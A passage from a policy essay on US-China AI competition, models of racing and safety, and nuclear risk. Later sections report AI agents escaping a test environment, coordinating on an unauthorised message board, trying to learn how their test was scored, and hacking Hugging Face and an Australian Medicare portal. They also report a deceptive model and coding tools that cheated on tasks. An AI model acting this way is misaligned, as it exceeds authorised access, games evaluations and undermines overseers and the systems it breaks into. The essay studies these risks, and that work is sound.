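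In the next step of the mechanism, the rival responds with similar policies of its own. The order of events is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence of cause. The United States introduced chip subsidies in 2022, and China set up a third, much larger chip fund in 2024. The Action Plan appeared in July 2025 and AI Plus a month later. However, China's first chip fund came eight years before the CHIPS Act, and in 2017 the Chinese government had already set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. AI Plus must have been in preparation well before the Action Plan appeared. American export controls, which cut China off from the best chips in October 2022, probably explain the third chip fund better than American subsidies do. The clearest case of imitation is American, since members of Congress openly defended the CHIPS Act as an answer to China.

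A state can respond to a rival's industrial policy with its own without creating a military danger. In the 1970s Japan's government subsidised research into memory chips, and Japanese companies later took much of the market. The United States responded with a trade agreement, tariffs and, from 1987, about $100 million a year for Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. The dispute was bitter, but few people feared a war because Japan was an ally under American military protection. Subsidies seem to raise the danger only between states that already distrust each other, as the United States and China do.

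Some of those who benefit from this spending have reasons to keep the rivalry going. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about an AI race comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

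Companies have used the race to argue for different policies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data while American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". In November 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times that China was going to win, and complained about Western regulation and energy costs. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason for strict chip controls, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell China more chips. The industry has a common interest in officials thinking of AI as a race, but companies disagree about what officials should do, which limits how far lobbying can push policy in one direction.

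So far, at least in the United States, voters seem to be slowing the AI race more than driving it. Subsidised chip plants employ people in Arizona, Ohio, Texas and New York, and members of Congress from those states will defend them. But data centres employ few people once built, and many neighbours dislike them. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties in the November 2026 midterm elections campaigned against job losses and against utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

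### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, a year before Trump compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, also wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority rating in defence procurement. Genesis is far more modest, as it funds hundreds of scientific projects and leaves private companies to build frontier models.

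Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for such a project is self-defeating. In their account, a government has reason to accept the dangers of racing to superintelligence only if the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and both governments know it, the trailing state expects its rival to be able to dominate it permanently, so it has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leading state has reason to hurry and may lose control of what it builds. If it keeps control, whoever commands the system could overpower courts, legislatures and opponents at home. If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, these dangers are smaller, but governments also have less reason to start a crash programme.

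Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that neither raced, even if it expected to win, and it races only because it doubts the other will hold back. Reassurance can solve that problem if each side can check what the other is doing.

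The argument depends on both governments understanding what superintelligence would mean. Rendall and his colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. If Chinese leaders dismiss it, they are unlikely to attack an American project. But they are also unlikely to be racing the United States to build superintelligence, which removes the main justification for the commission's proposal.

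Katzke and Futerman's argument also barely applies to a government that wants AI for ordinary economic reasons. An AI lead could be worth a great deal without being decisive. A government that expected AI to raise growth by one percentage point a year would have good reason to subsidise chips and power plants, even if it didn't believe it could ever disarm a rival. Most of the policies in both countries make sense on those grounds, so the argument counts against the commission's proposal but not against most actual industrial policy.

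*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a more hawkish objection. It rates the prospects for real cooperation with China as poor and treats even rough equality as dangerous, because an uncooperative equal would draw the United States into a race to the bottom over norms. It recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as it can, since the competition is already under way. The paper may be right that cooperation is difficult, but a plan to pull far ahead of a nuclear-armed rival needs some account of what the rival will do as the gap widens, which is the question Katzke and Futerman raise.

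The original Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone. Its scientists began work because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

### Whether China is racing

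Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the present race may also lack an opponent. In a passage quoted by Rendall and his colleagues, he calls the story of a China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes that China is sprinting for the goal American companies talk about, but does not deny that the two countries compete.

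Several facts support him. Rendall and his colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they see little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Many of China's best models are also open-weight, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought it was close to a decisive weapon. A secret programme remains possible, but it would need an enormous number of chips, and China has far less compute than the United States to divide among all its uses.

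Chinese official commentary makes the same case, but it is less reliable. In July, Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) discussed a New York Times comparison in which Americans treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons, to be guarded closely, and the Chinese treat it like nuclear energy, to be shared and sold. The editorial called the comparison imprecise but broadly right, and blamed "zero-sum" thinking in Washington for the export controls. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper and has a strong incentive to present China as the peaceful party. Chinese state media also seem inconsistent about the AI race, sometimes denying that it exists and sometimes reporting that China is doing well in it. Four days after the editorial, Global Times published another commentary, quoted by Asia Times, that described "the AI race between the US and China" as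 moving to "more specific and hard-fought fronts".

The American government has not acted like a state in an all-out race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and his colleagues take as a sign that it is not racing consistently. It cut research grants while proclaiming a new Manhattan Project. The $5 billion for Genesis is less than one percent of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. These companies are doing most of the racing, and several of them openly aim to build superintelligence.

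Even so, both governments are spending tens of billions of dollars to make their own chips, spread AI through their economies and win foreign customers. The evidence that the Chinese state is also racing to build superintelligence is weak, but American talk of such a race could help to start one. Rendall and his colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, and its leaders could then start the programme that the commission feared.

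### After the fall in AI shares

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow the building of data centres.

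A long slump would hurt the United States more than China at first, because private money pays for most of the American lead and the US government could not easily replace it. If the biggest companies cut their $670 billion in spending by a fifth, the gap would be $134 billion, more than two and a half times what the CHIPS Act provided for semiconductors. Any subsidy on that scale would need votes from Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Loan guarantees, defence contracts, looser rules and further share purchases would be easier, though some would also need congressional approval.

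In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. David Sacks of the White House replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any that failed. Later that month he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Refusing bailouts is a sensible rule for a competitive industry, but his later statement suggests how hard it might be to keep to that rule in a real slump, especially if the companies in trouble could warn that their failure would give China the lead.

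A slump in the AI industry could either strengthen or weaken strategic stability. If it persuaded leaders that AI will change the world slowly, they would have less to fear from each other's progress. But if American companies stalled while Chinese state funds kept investing, officials in Washington might begin to see the United States as the country in decline. Chinese planners already have trouble telling American commercial AI from military AI, and a government rescue would make this harder if it left the Pentagon as the companies' main customer and the Treasury as one of their largest shareholders.

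## Models of racing and safety

Rivals who all want safe AI may still do too little to make it safe. Suppose a company needs six months to test a new AI system. A competitor that skips the tests may win the customers or the military contract first. Both companies then have a reason to test less, although each would prefer that both test fully. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this problem. The models show which assumptions the argument depends on, but they can't prove that governments or companies behave this way.

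### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

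A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins safely when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way gives the follower an expected payoff of almost *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

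*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, since a disaster would hurt it too. But if its safety level is above Δ/*e*, the follower undercuts it, and the leader then does better by cutting its own safety than by accepting defeat. The two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*. If the leader's advantage Δ is at least *e*, it can choose complete safety without being undercut, so in general *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

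With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat. To win, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would not raise its expected payoff. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though neither team's capability has changed.

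Nobody knows the real values of Δ and *e* for the United States and China. Δ measures a team's lead as a fraction of the time it would save by dropping every precaution. A six-month lead would be a Δ of 0.5 if full precautions took a year, but only about 0.17 if they took three. An American lead of six to nine months could therefore leave room for a lot of the safety work or very little, depending on how long the work takes.

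### More information and more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity of 1 whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

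| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that knows its rival is close can win the prize with a small cut in safety, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities expects the same cut to improve its chances only slightly. Information can also lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

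More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Newer research also suggests that having more developers is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

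### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. Its examples are mostly military, and some are nuclear. In one, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, so that a breakdown in communications would not stop them. He knew this raised the risk that somebody down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. A modern equivalent might be an AI system that analyses intelligence faster than people can but wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent.

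Each state in the model has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up at random over time. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe. Below that, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning, but also the greatest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, with *e* again between 0 and 1.

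In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. What the states do depends on the risk of disaster each time one of them deploys its most powerful version:

- Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state can hold off until it catches up.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold off too, and if the trailing state catches up, both deploy weaker versions.

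Suppose safety research cuts the risk of using the most powerful version from 21 percent to 16 percent. Each use is safer, but both states now use it, so the total chance of disaster goes up. Economists call this risk compensation. Cutting the risk further, from 16 percent to 10, would reduce the total, because both states already use the most powerful version and could not respond by taking more risk.

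Safety research is more likely to help when rivals are very hostile, since they would probably deploy the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing partial safety advances with rival powers, or work on making a weaker version safe enough for states to prefer it. That advice assumes governments can judge the risk fairly accurately. If officials can't tell a 21 percent risk from a 16 percent one, a modest safety advance might not change their decision.

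The same model differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on the effect of a lead. In the earlier model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the trailing state can win with inferior technology, and it will gamble on that technology if it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then hurry as well, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it could get the same performance from technology it understood better. A tie can therefore be safer than a moderate gap, while a very large gap can be safe because the trailing state gives up. Measures that hold back a hostile rival could raise the risk if they leave it behind but still able to gamble.

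### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter anyone

It seems natural to expect that rivals would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Tan's model has two states deciding whether to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the damage each state suffers if it isn't, and *S* the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The expected payoffs are

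Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The leader and the follower face the same expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following, and a state deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because each state deploys there despite a negative expected payoff.

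If *S* = 0, π = 0.5, *I* = 10, *D* = 200 and *V* = 100, a state that deploys expects a payoff of 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. It expects −100 if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys first. It would deploy first at any *V* above 20, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 220. Doubling *D* to 400 raises the break-even *V* to 420, but the state still deploys first at any *V* above 20.

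Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so more destructive weapons give it a stronger reason to hold back. Refraining from deploying AGI offers no such protection, because a rival's AGI could destroy the state anyway.

The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q* if the first state waits, and that nothing happens otherwise. With *S* = 0, going first is then better only if

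π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

In the example, this requires *q* to be above 60 percent. If *D* rises from 200 to 2,000, *q* must be above 96 percent. So the size of the catastrophe does matter unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan defends assuming this certainty on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find such certainty implausible and add that a state's own choices affect whether its rival races. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak, which supports their view, but Tan's calculation would still apply to an American president who felt sure that China was racing.

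The contrast with nuclear weapons is also limited, because leaders who were certain that an enemy was about to launch would not expect waiting to keep them safe either. That fear underlies crisis instability, and it can overcome deterrence.

Fear of catastrophe could speed up a race if each side trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. The people most worried about AI may then have the strongest reason to build it. A state that thinks its own AGI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's gains an extra 0.1 × *D* from going first, which is 20 when *D* is 200 and 40 when *D* is 400.

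### Models in which restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice between careful and fast development before a race begins. Let *A* be the value of finishing first, *B* the value of finishing second, and *x* the chance that a careful state finishes first against a fast one. A state that chooses fast development against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also causes a shared loss *c*. If the gain is greater than *c*, each state races whatever the other does.

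If *c* is greater, mutual caution becomes stable too. With *A* − *B* = 100 and *x* = 0.3, any shared cost above 20 is enough. Racing remains stable because a state that expects its rival to race will incur the shared cost whether or not it races too. The result resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

Restraint is more likely in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because slowing down makes both rivals safer. Two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can last. When the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

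Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* finds instead that more information makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in its model choose only once, so none can respond to another's restraint. In a longer contest, openness lets each side see that the other is holding back.

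### How well the assumptions hold

All these models assume that safety measures slow development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing states will cut alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, to the minimum if it slows the growth of capabilities. This condition clearly holds for months of testing before a release. It holds less well for everyday reliability, because companies can't easily sell an AI agent that ignores instructions, and no army wants drones that attack its own troops. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, some supporters of racing also argue that slower development would slow safety research, because alignment researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to help with the work.

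Accidents can also delay a developer's work. Abraham and colleagues note that even minor ones might cause a public backlash that stalls it. But customers and soldiers mostly notice failures that happen often. An AI system that misreads warning data once in ten thousand cases could perform well for years and then fail during a nuclear crisis. Under competition, developers are most likely to skip precautions against such rare failures, because doing so seldom has visible consequences.

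The assumption that the winner takes all is harder to defend for economic competition. In Tan's example, a state deploys once AGI is worth more than 20 if the follower gets nothing, or more than 40 if the follower gets a quarter of the benefits. If the follower gets half, neither state has a reason to go first, however much AGI is worth. Open-weight models, copying and slow adoption help followers share in the gains from AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. The incentive for extreme corner-cutting is therefore strongest when leaders expect a technology to bring lasting military dominance, and much weaker when they expect ordinary economic growth.

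Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI, but in the United States private companies make most of those decisions, and they compete with each other as well as with China. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as anyone. A real company would lose its investment and might go out of business, but other people would bear most of the damage, so the company may take more risks than a government would. However, a government can impose the same safety rules on all its companies without first reaching an agreement with other countries. Such rules would reduce the pressure to race at home, though they might narrow the country's lead over foreign rivals.

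The trailing side in these models also cannot use force. In reality, the threat of attack could give the leading side another reason to cut safety work, because an extra year of testing would give its rival another year to attack.

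## Evidence of corner-cutting and its link to crises

The formal models assume that developers under pressure skip safety work. It is hard to check whether real companies do this, because they disclose little about their testing and nobody knows how they would have behaved without competitors. It also matters who the competitors are. If American companies hurry mainly to beat each other, an American law could slow them down, but better relations between Washington and Beijing would not. If they hurry to stay ahead of China, American politicians will be reluctant to pass that law.

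### Brundage's evidence

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that corner-cutting was already visible in 2025. According to the reports companies published with new models, outside testers got between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months for testing. Brundage accepted that some of the change might be due to companies learning to test faster. But if that explained all of it, he argued, they should also have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and several AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them.

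The GPT-4o episode suggests commercial pressure, though not quite the kind Brundage describes. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it released the model because users in trials liked the new version. More time would not have helped much, because the company already had the testers' warning and gave more weight to the model's popularity.

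Brundage also pointed to weak security. Experts at RAND had judged that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers, yet those companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A foreign government that stole such a system might use it more recklessly than its developer would. But weak security isn't always a choice, since Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND as saying that RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

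Most of Brundage's examples involve American companies competing with each other for customers. These companies would have had similar reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies are more direct evidence. Brundage noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did. OpenAI's clause applied if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change, and to check first that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

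A clause like this doesn't prove that a company has cut corners. It could even encourage restraint, because a developer that expects its rivals to match its weakest safeguards has less to gain by weakening them. That only works if developers can see each other's safeguards, and a company could also use the clause as an excuse to weaken its own.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment had been part of earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed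 "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic's own announcement gave three reasons, and competition between companies was only part of the story:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
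- American politics had turned against regulation. Policymakers were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- Some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The second reason involves competition between states. Racing also contributes to the first, since a slower industry would have time to finish its trials.

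The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, but it says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because it expected pressure, before a careless rival had forced the choice. It kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025 against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it began to publish regular reports on risk. The episode is good evidence that competition weakens promises about the future, but much weaker evidence that it has already reduced safety work.

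Anthropic replaced the old commitment with conditional ones for models that could fully replace its own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. The policy also makes no exception for foreign competitors, so a Chinese laboratory a few months behind could release Anthropic from the first commitment.

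### Governments and the rival's example

Rivalry between countries affects safety mainly through the laws that governments repeal or decline to pass. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In his December 2025 order on AI, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge US states' AI laws in court. Rendall and colleagues quote his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and warn of a race to the bottom in both regulation and companies' own practices.

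Congress had not acted, but California and New York passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These laws apply to all the leading American companies, so if the federal government blocks the laws in the name of beating China, it will increase the competitive pressure among those companies.

It is hard to say how much of this policy comes from fear of China. Many American politicians and executives would oppose AI regulation anyway because of its cost, and competition with China gives them a patriotic argument against it.

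That argument is harder to sustain because China has in some respects regulated AI more tightly than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body issued a revised safety framework that covers loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

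These measures do less to address the risks discussed here than they might seem to. The 2025 framework isn't binding. The 2023 rules mostly cover political content and exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would probably not apply when a developer first encounters the dangers of a new frontier model in its own laboratory.

Chinese regulators also worry about holding back their industry. They softened several demands on developers before finalizing the 2023 rules. In 2025 the State Council left a general AI law out of its annual legislative plan, after including it for two years. Chinese authorities did not publicly cite the United States in either decision, so the rivalry's influence can only be inferred. Chinese officials come closer to mentioning the rivalry when they argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, as AsiaOne's *US,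 China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports.

### When safety pays

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

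This delay is the clearest case of a leading company putting safety ahead of speed, and OpenAI had plenty of reasons to hurry. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, mentioned OpenAI's preparations for a possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing and a claim by the Chinese company Moonshot that its new model outperformed an American competitor's. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also came two months after OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into another company's computers, so it may be better evidence of how a company reacts to an embarrassing accident than of its ability to resist competition beforehand.

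Jackson, writing for RAND, argues that accidents offset the benefits of AI, which is a reason to expect more such decisions. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts, however good the safety devices. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

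On this view, a country that adopts AI later can overtake the leader if it has fewer losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion of it to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion. The first is $120 billion ahead when the second begins, but the second catches up six years later and leads from then on. Jackson thinks resilience is a greater advantage when accidents are more severe and spread more easily between systems.

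Jackson's argument is of limited use for nuclear stability, for two reasons. He focuses mostly on how a country uses AI and how well its companies, infrastructure and citizens cope with failures, so a government could follow his advice and still race to build the most powerful models. His argument also works best for harm that a country suffers itself. If an American agent damages a Chinese system, China suffers the harm, and the United States has a self-interested reason to prevent this only if China retaliates or the damage hurts the United States in some other way.

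### The intrusions of 2026

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole operation to autonomous AI agents. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, but it did not know which model had powered them or who was responsible. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

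On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack were its own (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). They had been taking part in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, according to a notice published three days later by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency. They had started trying to escape from the test environment around 9 July (The News International, *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, 2026). OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its own agent was responsible (Stimson, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, 2026). By the time it noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

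No person or government had chosen Hugging Face as a target. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. About 1,200 of them had been communicating through a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

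OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the incident, but it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Its agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

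Competition might explain why OpenAI did not stop to deal with these warnings, but nobody has established that it does. The company was running a safety test meant to measure a danger, not skipping one, but it failed to contain the models or watch them closely enough.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website connected with Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026 and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

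Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the time that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how slowly it was disclosed. He was "extremely concerned", ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But Australia is an American ally and treated the breach as a company's misconduct.

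### From an intrusion to a nuclear crisis

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, or vice versa, the victim would have more reason to suspect its rival's intelligence services. The table shows how such an accident could lead to a nuclear crisis, and how much of that sequence has happened.

| Step | Known cases by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer loses control of an AI agent | OpenAI, 2026 |
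| The agent breaks into a foreign government's computers | Australia, June 2026 |
| The victim detects the intrusion but can't identify who is responsible | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| A government wrongly blames a rival state | None involving an AI agent |
| The intrusion affects nuclear command or warning systems | None |
| Leaders put nuclear forces on alert, or use them, in response | None |

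Even the first three steps have not clearly occurred together in one incident, because Hugging Face is a private American company and Australia seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI.

Wrongly blaming a state is the easiest of the remaining steps to imagine, because it has already happened with human hackers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Because of the timing, American officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. China could make the same mistake if an AI agent broke into its military computers during a dispute over Taiwan.

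Officials may be quicker to suspect a government if they already think of AI as a weapon. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to AsiaOne. An AI agent can also make thousands of attempts in a weekend, which may look to the victim like the work of a large, well-funded organisation. Terrorists using a stolen or freely available model could cause the same confusion.

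Reaching a nuclear system would be much harder. Nuclear-armed states try to keep their command networks separate from the public internet, and an agent trying to cheat on a test has little reason to look for them. It is more likely to end up in a company's servers or a health department's website. But nuclear forces also rely on power companies, communications providers and contractors, whose computers may be easier to reach. An agent that got into those computers might worry the state that relies on them, even if it never reached a weapons system.

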